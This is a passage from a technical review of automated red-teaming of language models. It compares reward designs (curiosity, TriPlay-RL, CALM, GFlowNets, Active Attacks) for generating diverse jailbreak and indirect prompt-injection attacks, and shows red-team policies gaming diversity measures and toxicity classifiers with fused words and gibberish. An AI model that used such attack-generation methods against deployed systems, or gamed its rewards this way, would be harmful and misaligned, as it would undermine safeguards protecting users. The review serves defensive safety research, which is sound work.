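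They also applied the method to *indirect prompt injection*, in which an instruction hidden in a web page or a tool's output makes the target do something its user didn't ask for. For these attacks, the judge alone determined success. The table shows averages over ten attempts at each of 1,102 held-out goals.

| | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
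| Trained on single attempts | 0.32 ± 0.10 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 |
| Trained on repeated attempts | 0.42 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 |
| Repeated attempts, style reward | 0.35 ± 0.03 | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |

Overall diversity was almost as high as without training, which again suggests that it comes from the varied goals. The style reward raised style diversity from 0.50 to 0.62, though the ranges overlap, and lowered success by 7 percentage points. This experiment has no curiosity baseline because the curiosity method needs a single classifier that can judge every test case.

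Beutel and colleagues found that multiplying the reward terms was the most effective way to make the policy optimize for all its objectives together. The comparison with curiosity rewards can't confirm this, because the methods also differ in their goals, example prompts and repeated attempts. The method needs a supply of varied goals and a reliable judge, and each training example takes five attempts. Results also varied considerably between runs and were sensitive to details of the reward.

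### Comparing only with past successes

*TriPlay-RL*, from January 2026, keeps both similarity measures but applies them only to successful test cases, comparing each with a pool of earlier successes. Failures receive no similarity penalty or novelty credit and don't enter the pool, so the policy can retry a promising phrasing that hasn't worked yet without losing reward.

For a similarity $s$ between 0 and 1, the penalty is

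$$e^{ks} - 1, \qquad k = \ln(11/6) \approx 0.61.$$

The reward subtracts twice this penalty for Self-BLEU and four times this penalty for embedding similarity. These weights explain the strange constant. The penalty is 5/6 at $s = 1$ and the weights add up to 6, so the largest possible deduction is exactly 5. The exponential is meant to punish high similarity more than proportionally, but $k$ is so small that the curve is nearly straight. At $s = 0.5$ the penalty is 0.35, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

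The formulas as printed would reward copying instead of penalizing it. They give the similarities a minus sign, so a perfect copy would get a "penalty" of about −2.7, and subtracting that would raise the reward. The implementation presumably uses positive similarities. It must also average the cosine similarities, although the equation, like the one in curiosity-driven red-teaming, sums them.

The rest of the reward is a graded success score against several target models and a bonus for preserving the meaning of the request the red-team model rewrites. Each training cycle updates the red-team model, then the target, then the evaluator that judges responses. The ablation removes the cycle, the diversity penalty or both. Diversity here is one minus the average of the two similarity measures over 1,000 test cases.

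| | Diversity | Success, easier target | Success, harder target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Cycle only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Against the easier target, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, the penalty lowered success by 5.5 percentage points with the cycle and by 3.1 without it. Against the harder target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, success rose slightly, perhaps because a policy that has collapsed onto one attack has no other attack to use when a target resists it. But the 0.6-point rise with the cycle is too small to mean much. If each rate comes from about a thousand test cases, the rise amounts to six successes.

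The cycle did far more for diversity than the penalty did. In Tava's experiments, by contrast, updating the target delayed the narrowing but hardly changed its final extent. The two results may not conflict, because the cycle in TriPlay-RL also retrains the evaluator and its red-team model attacks several targets. The ablation only weakly supports using the pool of successes in particular, because it has no version that compares test cases with the full history.

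In this design, a successful attack that resembles earlier ones can still earn less than a failed attack if the deduction for similarity is larger than the reward for success. The pool of past successes also keeps attacks that the retrained target now refuses. If later training makes the target vulnerable to one of them again, the policy earns less reward for finding it. Comparing new attacks only with past successes takes less computation than comparing them with all past attacks, but training three models in rotation still takes substantial computation.

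### Novelty of individual tokens

The novelty rewards described so far are computed on a finished test case. In *CALM*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead reward novelty at each token, so the policy gets feedback while it is writing, before the target has responded. They developed the method for auditing models that can only be queried. One task is to find an inoffensive prompt that elicits a toxic reply about a public figure from the target.

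The bonus depends on two quantities. One is $P(h_s)$, how often the current policy generates token $s$, which the method represents by its embedding $h_s$. The other is $\rho(h_s)$, a weighted average of how often past versions of the policy generated it. The objective includes the term

$$J_I = \sum_s \sqrt{\frac{P(h_s)}{\rho(h_s)}}.$$

A small increase in $P$ raises this term at a rate of $1/(2\sqrt{P\rho})$. The rate is 50 for a token that makes up 1 per cent of both current and past output, and 5,000 for one that makes up 0.01 per cent of both. The policy therefore gains most from words it has hardly used, and the gain shrinks as they become common. Because the method works with embeddings, a word close in meaning to an overused one should also count as less novel than an unrelated word.

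CALM estimates how often each region of the embedding space has been visited, so it doesn't need to compare each test case with thousands of stored texts. But it assumes that new words lead to new attacks. A new question made by rearranging familiar words receives almost no novelty reward, while a string of rare word fragments receives a large one, and some of the published test cases contain fragments run together into meaningless words. CALM also adds the novelty reward to the success reward at a fixed weight, as the curiosity method does.

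CALM outperformed the curiosity method in Lee and Lee's comparison, but the curiosity baseline performed so badly there that the result is weak evidence about the token-level bonus. In the original experiments, Zheng and colleagues found that even a policy as small as GPT-2 could elicit unwanted responses from Llama-3-8B.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

All these methods maximise a reward, and they need a novelty term to stop the policy from settling on the single best test case. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) instead train the policy as a *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. It should therefore write two equally rewarding test cases equally often.

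The reward for a test case is

$$W(x) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_y[\log R(y)]\Big)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma},$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly the policy prefers successful and natural text. Training minimises the loss

$$\big(\log Z + \log \pi(x) - \log W(x)\big)^2,$$

in which $Z$ is a learned constant. The loss is zero for every test case only when $\pi(x) = W(x)/Z$. If the policy writes something too often, the loss pushes its probability down, and if too rarely, up.

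Of the three harmless questions from the first section, the day-off and cooking questions each score 0.8 and the time question scores 0.2. The reference model writes the day-off question with probability 0.5, the cooking question with probability 0.1 and the time question with probability 0.4. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the time question falls to nearly zero and the day-off question settles at 83 per cent. The cooking question keeps the other 17 per cent, whereas success-only training did nothing to stop it from disappearing.

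This ideal distribution is close to the best policy under a KL penalty, discussed earlier. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that for text, a GFlowNet is equivalent to reinforcement learning with maximum entropy. In practice, the training differs. PPO needs fresh samples from the current policy, but the GFlowNet loss works on any test case, regardless of its source. About half of the training samples come from a store of earlier ones, so a rare success can keep influencing the policy after it is found.

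The results are sensitive to $\beta$. A test case that scores 0.9 is 1.1 times as likely as one that scores 0.8 at $\beta = 1$, about 3 times as likely at 0.1 and 130,000 times as likely at 0.01. Lee and colleagues found that most settings gave either success or diversity, but not both, so they added a second stage. They discard the trained policy, keep the stored test cases that pass thresholds for success and naturalness, and train the original model to imitate them. Every test case that passes counts equally, however far it exceeds the thresholds, which is close to what Zhao and colleagues wanted for DiveR-CT.

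They trained red-team models against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google chat model, and then tried the resulting test cases on ten other models. The table gives success rates averaged over five runs.

| | Gemma-2b-it | Ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Success-only training | 98.5% | 0% on nine, 90.8% on one |
| Curiosity-driven red-teaming | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage | 11.6% | 4.5–43.6% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 22.9–77.2% |

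The second stage matters. Transfer to other models is also evidence of variety, and it doesn't depend on a similarity measure. The success-only model wrote almost the same prompt every time, and nine of the ten other models resisted it.

The zero for curiosity-driven red-teaming is harder to interpret, because the method also found no successes against Llama-2-7b-chat, where Hong and colleagues had found some. Its test cases against Llama-2 were very diverse, so the novelty rewards had probably dominated training before the policy found an attack that worked. This is a weakness of fixed weights, but the experiment shows only that one configuration failed, not that novelty rewards can't do better. Against the weaker GPT-2 and Dolly models, the curiosity method found effective attacks, though they were less varied than the GFlowNet's. The later comparison in *Stable-GFlowNet* is consistent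 with this result.

The GFlowNet also took less time than the curiosity method. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, its two stages took under two days in total, compared with more than four days. The second stage took only two hours, and a developer can repeat it for a new target by rescoring the stored test cases.

Like an entropy bonus, sampling in proportion to reward treats every distinct text as a separate item, so an idea with a thousand effective wordings takes up far more of the output than an idea with one. Zhao and colleagues object that the method relies on a starting collection of 3,003 known toxic prompts and gives the policy no incentive to look for successes far from those it has already seen.

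A *quality-diversity archive* deals with the first problem by sorting attacks into categories that people define beforehand and looking for a good attack in each, so it can only be as varied as those categories. Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, builds such an archive by having language models rewrite stored prompts, without reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues point out that it needs hand-designed categories, carefully written prompts for the models involved and human-written attacks to start from.

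### Retraining the target

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that GFlowNets also tend to stay with whatever weaknesses they find first. Its answer is to remove those weaknesses. The reward formula stays the same, but the target changes:

1. The red-team model trains against the target for a fixed number of steps, and the program saves every successful test case.
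2. The target writes refusals to the saved test cases and trains on them, so those attacks stop earning a reward.
3. The program resets the red-team model to its original weights and empties its store of training samples.
4. The cycle repeats, by default for five rounds.
5. A final red-team model learns to imitate the successful test cases from all the rounds.

Active Attacks uses the target's refusals, instead of an encoder or an n-gram count, to determine what counts as similar to an old test case. A paraphrase of an old test case earns reward only if the target has not learned to refuse it as well.

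Yun and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 red-team model and four small chat models as targets. They fine-tuned each target to refuse 1,024 test cases from one method and then attacked it with test cases from the others. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, averaged over the four targets and three runs. The novelty baseline is PPO with only the embedding reward, without Self-BLEU.

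| Target fine-tuned on attacks from | Novelty baseline | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| no method | 81.5% | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| novelty baseline | 0.0% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| GFlowNet | 16.4% | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| Active Attacks | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The first row shows that, against the unmodified targets, Active Attacks succeeded on average about 8 percentage points less often than the plain GFlowNet. The other rows show the benefit of Active Attacks. Nearly half of its attacks still succeeded against a target trained on the novelty baseline's attacks, whereas almost no attacks succeeded against a target trained on Active Attacks.

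The paper's headline figure is an improvement from 0.07 to 31.28 per cent, or more than 400 times. Both numbers come from one target. Of Active Attacks' test cases, 31.28 per cent succeeded against that target after it was trained on the GFlowNet's test cases, while 0.07 per cent of the GFlowNet's succeeded after it was trained on Active Attacks'. The averages in the table, 28.1 and 0.2 per cent, show the same advantage with a smaller ratio.

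The novelty baseline's results again varied widely between runs. Against two of the four targets, its three runs had an average success rate of about 67 per cent with a standard deviation of 47 points, as would result from two runs near 100 per cent and one near zero. Beutel and colleagues' curiosity runs had a similarly wide spread. Adding the Active Attacks cycle to the novelty baseline also made its attacks stronger, so the two approaches can be usefully combined.

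Retraining the target doesn't guarantee variety. The red-team models in AdvGRPO and in Tava's experiments produced less varied attacks over time even though their targets kept learning. Active Attacks also resets the red-team model after each round so that it doesn't keep favoring the attacks it learned earlier, and this reset may matter more than retraining the target.

The method depends on how well the refusal training generalises. If the target learns to refuse only exact wordings, the policy can keep rewording the same attack. If it learns to refuse too broadly, it may also block untried attacks, and the policy will then miss faults that the original target still has. Most of the attacks that the method did find also worked on the original targets (first table row), which is somewhat reassuring.

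The retraining added 1 hour and 18 minutes, or 6 per cent, to a run of about 22.5 hours. A bigger obstacle is that it requires access to the target's weights or a way to fine-tune it, which an outside tester usually won't have. Training against a small open model may be a partial substitute. Yun and colleagues used attacks found against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to fine-tune nine other models, with up to 70 billion parameters. Those models then resisted 97 to 99 per cent of the attacks from all the methods, compared with 47 to 91 per cent after fine-tuning on attacks from the novelty baseline.

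## Whether higher diversity scores mean wider coverage

Developers want varied test cases to improve *coverage*, which means finding as many as possible of the prompts on which the target fails. Nobody can measure coverage directly, since that would require a complete list of those prompts. Studies instead report diversity scores for the test cases a method found, and these scores are often also terms in the method's reward.

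### When the reward is also the measure

Hong and colleagues rewarded their policy for low Self-BLEU and low cosine similarity, then measured its diversity with the same two quantities. Zhao and colleagues also used the same n-gram sizes and sentence encoder in training and evaluation. A high score on such a measure shows that the optimisation worked, but it is weak evidence of coverage, because the policy may have raised the score in ways unrelated to finding new faults.

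A method can look best because it was rewarded for the quantity being measured. DiveR-CT, for example, had its highest mean embedding distance in the version that optimised mean distance. In Beutel and colleagues' unsafe-content experiment, the version rewarded for style diversity scored higher on style diversity, while the version rewarded for overall diversity scored slightly higher on overall diversity. They reasonably take this as evidence that their method works as intended, but it also means that which version ranks first depends on the measure.

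A set of questions can also get a high diversity score while covering little. Suppose a target gives bad answers on ten harmless topics, nine about the household and one about tax law. The encoder gives all questions on the same topic the same vector. Any two household topics have cosine similarity 0.6, and tax law has similarity 0 to each of them. Set A is half tax law and half cooking, one of the household topics, while set B divides its questions equally among all ten topics.

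| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Topics covered | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Vendi score | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Chance that two questions differ in topic | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Set A has the higher mean distance because its two topics are as far apart as any in the example. Most pairs in set B differ in topic, but two household topics are only 0.4 apart. Rewarding a policy for mean distance would therefore push it toward set A.

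The other measures rank the sets correctly. But every score is calculated from the test cases alone, so none would change if the target also failed on ninety topics that neither set includes. Set B would then cover a tenth of the faults instead of all of them.

### Signs of gaming

Beutel and colleagues introduced their length penalty to stop the red-team model from padding its attacks and to favor the short, simple attacks that real people are more likely to come up with. The penalty doesn't affect attacks below a set length, and it roughly halves the reward of any attack at least twice that long.

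The penalty did not remove all superficial variety. In Beutel and colleagues' prompt-injection examples for the style reward, the first attempt at a goal typically asks for the response to begin with the answer to an unrelated question. The tenth attempt makes the same request and adds a slangy closing remark. An encoder may well register the change of tone as a new style, but a defence that stopped the first attempt would probably also stop the tenth.

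Malformed words are another sign that higher diversity scores may not mean wider coverage. Zhao and colleagues print ten test cases from curiosity-driven red-teaming against their GPT-2 target. Six contain fused words, invented words or long hyphenated chains, and eight are yes-or-no questions about whether some group is bad or does something bad. This pattern is what one would expect from a policy that exploits Self-BLEU's weakness in handling fused words. The examples that Hong and colleagues chose from their own experiment with Dolly also include a fused word.

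DiveR-CT keeps the Self-BLEU reward, and its ten examples also contain some odd compounds. Half of the examples ask for humour or satire. The set is more varied than the curiosity method's, but ten examples picked by the researchers behind one of the two methods can't show how common either problem is.

Beutel and colleagues similarly write that the diversity of their curiosity baseline seemed high by their measures, but that its attacks looked fairly uniform to the human eye. Its diversity score was still only a third of the untrained model's. This is an informal impression from the developers of a competing method.

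### False successes

Diversity scores usually measure variety only among the test cases that a classifier labels successful. If the classifier wrongly labels failed cases successful, those cases count towards the score too.

The clearest case is the attack by Hong and colleagues on Llama-2-7b-chat. Meta had reported that this model gave no toxic responses to a standard set of prompts, as judged by the ToxiGen classifier. Hong and colleagues' curiosity policy found 196 prompts that drew responses the same classifier rated as toxic, which they present as a success against a carefully trained model.

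The printed examples don't support that reading. They are mostly ordinary or muddled questions, and the target's usual reply is a polite statement that the question makes no sense. In one example, the question is how to tell whether a cat is a good friend. The reply is that cats can't be friends with humans, and the classifier gives it a 0.99 probability of being toxic. A reply about the number of dogs in a litter gets 0.67. Some of these replies are silly, and a developer might want to fix them, but they aren't toxic.

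The system prompt probably contributed, because it instructed the target to explain what was wrong with any question that made no sense. Muddled questions therefore produced flat statements about what children, cats or dogs cannot do. The classifier was trained on a dataset of implicit hate speech, and these statements may have resembled the demeaning generalisations in it.

Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to try to provoke the same model for five minutes each. None of their 100 prompts drew a response rated above 0.5. The researchers see this as a sign of the strength of automated red-teaming, but 100 prompts are too few to show that. If the policy wrote 40,000 test cases, as in the other instruction tasks, its success rate was about 0.5 per cent, and 100 attempts at that rate would have a 61 per cent chance of all failing. The participants were also trying to provoke toxic replies,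 which is a different task from finding the classifier's mistakes.

Searching widely against a well-defended target makes false successes hard to avoid. Suppose a classifier catches every toxic response but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, and a policy writes 100,000 different prompts. If 30 per cent of the prompts draw toxic responses, the classifier flags 30,000 real failures and 700 false ones. If only 0.1 per cent do, it flags 100 real failures and 999 false ones, so 91 per cent of the apparent successes are false.

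Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the policy learns to produce whatever the classifier flags. A policy rewarded only for success may settle on one classifier error and repeat it. Adding a novelty reward encourages it to find many different errors, each of which looks like another fault in the target. Beutel and colleagues call this an open problem, though they have seen anecdotal signs that narrower criteria for the judge help.

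Gibberish is an extreme example. According to *Stable-GFlowNet*, toxicity classifiers score meaningless text at around 0.2 to 0.3. When the success score was the only reward, two versions of the GFlowNet method converged on gibberish and found no successful attacks. Multiplying the reward by the text's probability under the reference model raised the number of distinct groups to 14 and 20.

A narrower filter worked better, raising the counts to 67 and 108. It averages the log-probabilities of only the few least probable tokens in a test case and sets the reward to zero if that average is too low. Because it ignores the other tokens, it doesn't penalise a prompt for being long. It might also catch many fused words, whose pieces are usually improbable in sequence.

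A second classifier offers a partial check on the first, and DiveR-CT did best under the one that Zhao and colleagues used. But they name two different classifiers for this test. In the main text, it is a hate-speech detector built for Danish, which would be an odd choice for scoring English responses. In the appendix, it is the English classifier that Hong and colleagues had used in training.

Even a suitable second classifier can't reveal mistakes that both classifiers make. In Hong and colleagues' Dolly experiment, the training classifier agreed closely with two others, but GPT-4 disagreed with nearly half of the training classifier's toxic labels.

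In Zhao and colleagues' attacks on the Llama chat models, all six printed examples from success-only training are refusals. In each, the target declines to define an insult or to supply a picture, and the classifier, again ToxiGen, rates the refusal as toxic, perhaps because it repeats words from the request. Most of the successes behind the method's success rate of about 60 per cent may therefore be refusals. This weakens the comparison in which the curiosity method seemed to succeed much less often than success-only training against harder targets, because nobody knows how many of the extra successes were real.

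### Measures outside the reward

Friedman and Dieng adapted the Vendi score from ecology, where researchers describe the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species. *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it for any set of $n$ items with a similarity function that gives each item a similarity of 1 to itself. The similarities between all pairs form a matrix $K$, and

$$\mathrm{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big),$$

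where $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$. These numbers describe how the set divides among independent directions. They are never negative and add up to 1, so the formula can treat them as probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy.

Set A in the example has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and the rest are zero, which gives a score of 2. Set B has one eigenvalue of 0.58, which mostly reflects what the household topics share, one of 0.10 for tax law, and eight of 0.04 for the differences between household topics. Its score of 4.8 is lower than 10 because the household topics resemble one another, but it is still more than twice set A's score.

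The Vendi score therefore corrects the main fault of mean distance. In DiveR-CT, however, it is only partly independent of the reward, because Zhao and colleagues calculate one version with the training encoder and the other with n-grams of the same sizes as in training. The encoder produces 384 numbers per sentence, so the matrix built from them has at most 384 eigenvalues above zero and the score can't exceed 384, however many meanings the sample contains. Computing time also limits the sample size. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) reports that the eigenvalue calculation generally takes time proportional to $n^3$ for a sample of $n$ sentences, so a sample 100 times as large takes a million times as long.

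*Distinct-n*, a simpler measure, is the number of different n-grams in a collection divided by the total number of n-grams. It needs no encoder, and it falls when the policy repeats a phrase throughout the collection. At the methods' highest success rates, 10 per cent of DiveR-CT's words and 33 per cent of its two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 4 and 19 per cent for the curiosity method. At the middle success rate, the two methods' distinct-n scores were almost equal, even though DiveR-CT's n-gram Vendi score was much higher. Distinct-n counts every fused word as new, so fused words distort it as easily as they distort Self-BLEU. It also tends to fall as a collection grows, so comparisons need collections of equal size.

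Zhao and colleagues also measured the n-gram overlap between the generated test cases and an existing collection of harmful requests. As the curiosity method's success weight fell from 1.0 to 0.3, its Self-BLEU diversity rose, but its two-word overlap with the collection fell from 0.019 to 0.011. DiveR-CT's overlap rose from 0.023 to 0.030 as its required score fell. The curiosity method's additional variety seems to have taken it further from ordinary harmful requests. This is not necessarily bad, since an automated search is supposed to find attacks that nobody has written down. But together with the malformed words, the lower overlap suggests that much of the variety was odd spelling and phrasing.

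Measuring diversity by category of harm avoids counting differences in wording. Yun and colleagues noticed that prompts with a high mean embedding distance could still fall into a few categories. Three of their GFlowNet examples ask in different words how to find out where somebody lives, and all three fall under privacy. They therefore introduced *categorical distance*, the chance that two prompts from the set belong to different categories, as assigned by a guard model. In the invented example, with topics as categories, categorical distance is 0.50 for set A and 0.90 for set B.

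By this measure, both the plain GFlowNet and PPO with a novelty reward had trouble producing variety, although their embedding distances were relatively high. A policy can't raise its categorical distance by rewording a request, unless the new wording misleads the guard model. But the measure ignores differences within a category, so a hundred quite different privacy attacks count as the same. Sorting attacks by strategy has the same limitation. In Tava's third run, the attacks grew more alike although they were evenly spread across strategies.

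The success classifier also limits which categories of attack a policy can find. When Zhao and colleagues replaced theirs with Llama Guard 2, which covers more topics, DiveR-CT began to write attacks related to cybersecurity. The earlier policies had not found these, probably because the old classifier did not reward them. Even with the new classifier, the curiosity method and success-only training did not find them.

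Another approach is to list the goals in advance and check how many the attacks achieve. Beutel and colleagues did this with their second judge. The version trained on single attempts fulfilled the specific request 15 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the two multi-step versions, yet the multi-step versions scored higher on overall diversity and style diversity. All the percentages are low, but in this case higher diversity scores went with narrower coverage of the intended goals.

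Whether attacks transfer to other models is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues' GFlowNet attacks worked on many models, which was evidence of their variety. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes red-teaming used to make OpenAI's frontier models more robust, reports that attacks from an early training run did not always transfer between targets. It interprets this as a sign of diversity, because the red-team model had found strategies specific to each target. Poor transfer could result from either a narrow search or one well adapted to its target, so other evidence is needed to interpret it.

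Human readers can recognise a familiar idea in new words, and in Tevet and Berant's tests they judged variety of content much better than n-gram measures did. But they can only read a small sample, and reading it shows no more about what is missing than calculating a diversity score does.

### Whether the prompts make better training data

Developers use successful attacks to train the target model to refuse. Attacks that cover more of the model's faults should make it safer against attacks from other sources, so measuring that safety after training is a practical way to compare coverage without defining diversity.

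Zhao and colleagues ran this test on their GPT-2 target. They paired successful test cases from success-only training, the curiosity method and DiveR-CT with refusals drawn at random from 50 that GPT-4 Turbo had written. For every refusal, the training data also contained two ordinary instructions, so that the model would stay helpful. They trained three models per method and tested them on three outside collections of harmful requests.

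The curiosity method's data made the model safer than data from success-only training, and DiveR-CT's data made it safer still. The model lost little general ability. This is good evidence for the diversity terms, because none of the test prompts came from the methods being compared. Zhao and colleagues plausibly attribute DiveR-CT's lead to broader coverage, but its test cases also resembled ordinary harmful requests more closely than the curiosity method's did, and that alone could have helped on the test prompts.

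Yun and colleagues' results on larger models are less favourable to novelty rewards. The table shows the share of attacks, pooled from all the methods, that the targets resisted after fine-tuning on each method's attacks. The first column of results covers the four small models that the red-team models had attacked directly. The second covers nine larger models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, which received only the attacks found against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Two of the nine are also in the first column, where each received the attacks found against itself.

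| Source of the training attacks | Models attacked directly | Nine larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | 52.3% | 75.3% |
| Imitating known attacks | 55.8% | 75.6% |
| Success-only training | 81.5% | 72.7% |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 82.9% | 74.4% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% | 76.6% |
| Active Attacks | 99.7% | 98.6% |

The novelty reward beat success-only training by 1.4 percentage points on the models attacked directly, less than the standard deviation of either method's result. It was ahead by 1.7 points on the nine larger models, but only because of Llama-3.1-8B; both methods averaged 73.0 per cent on the other eight. Data from imitating known attacks did slightly better than either method.

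The comparison is a flawed test of novelty rewards because the two methods used different training algorithms and the novelty reward measured only embedding similarity. The test set also includes each method's own attacks, which favours a method such as Active Attacks, whose attacks can't be stopped using other methods' data. Still, a reward that greatly widened coverage should have shown a larger benefit.

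The equivalent test in *Stable-GFlowNet* lets us compare a diversity count with the protection gained by training on the attacks. Each row of the table lists the attacks that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 target was fine-tuned to refuse, and shows how often two methods' attacks still succeeded afterwards. None of the attacks used for fine-tuning came from the curiosity method.

| Target fine-tuned on attacks from | Distinct groups | The study's own attacks | GFlowNet attacks |
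|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 83.2% | 64.1% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 56.3% | 19.9% |
| GFlowNet | 18 | 22.5% | 4.7% |
| The study's own method | 134 | 0.8% | 0.03% |

The method with the most groups gave the best protection. But the GFlowNet, with 18 groups, protected the target much better than Jailbreak-R1, with 75. This may be partly because the GFlowNet and the study's own method are closely related and write similar attacks. Jailbreak-R1 was also at a disadvantage because only about 7 per cent of its test cases worked on the original target. So the number of groups is a useful sign, but it doesn't determine how much a target learns from the attacks.

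Supporters of novelty rewards can argue that self-BLEU and embedding similarity only have to push the policy away from endless copies, and that the other prompts it finds may improve the training data even if the scores exaggerate their variety. Zhao and colleagues' experiment supports this for a small model with weak defences. On larger models, the big improvements came from GFlowNet training combined with retraining the target or filtering the reward, and the novelty reward on its own added almost nothing. A stricter test would train the same red-team model with the same algorithm, once with the novelty terms and once without, and fine-tune a separate copy of a large target on an equal number of verified successes from each run. It would then attack both copies with prompts from neither run.
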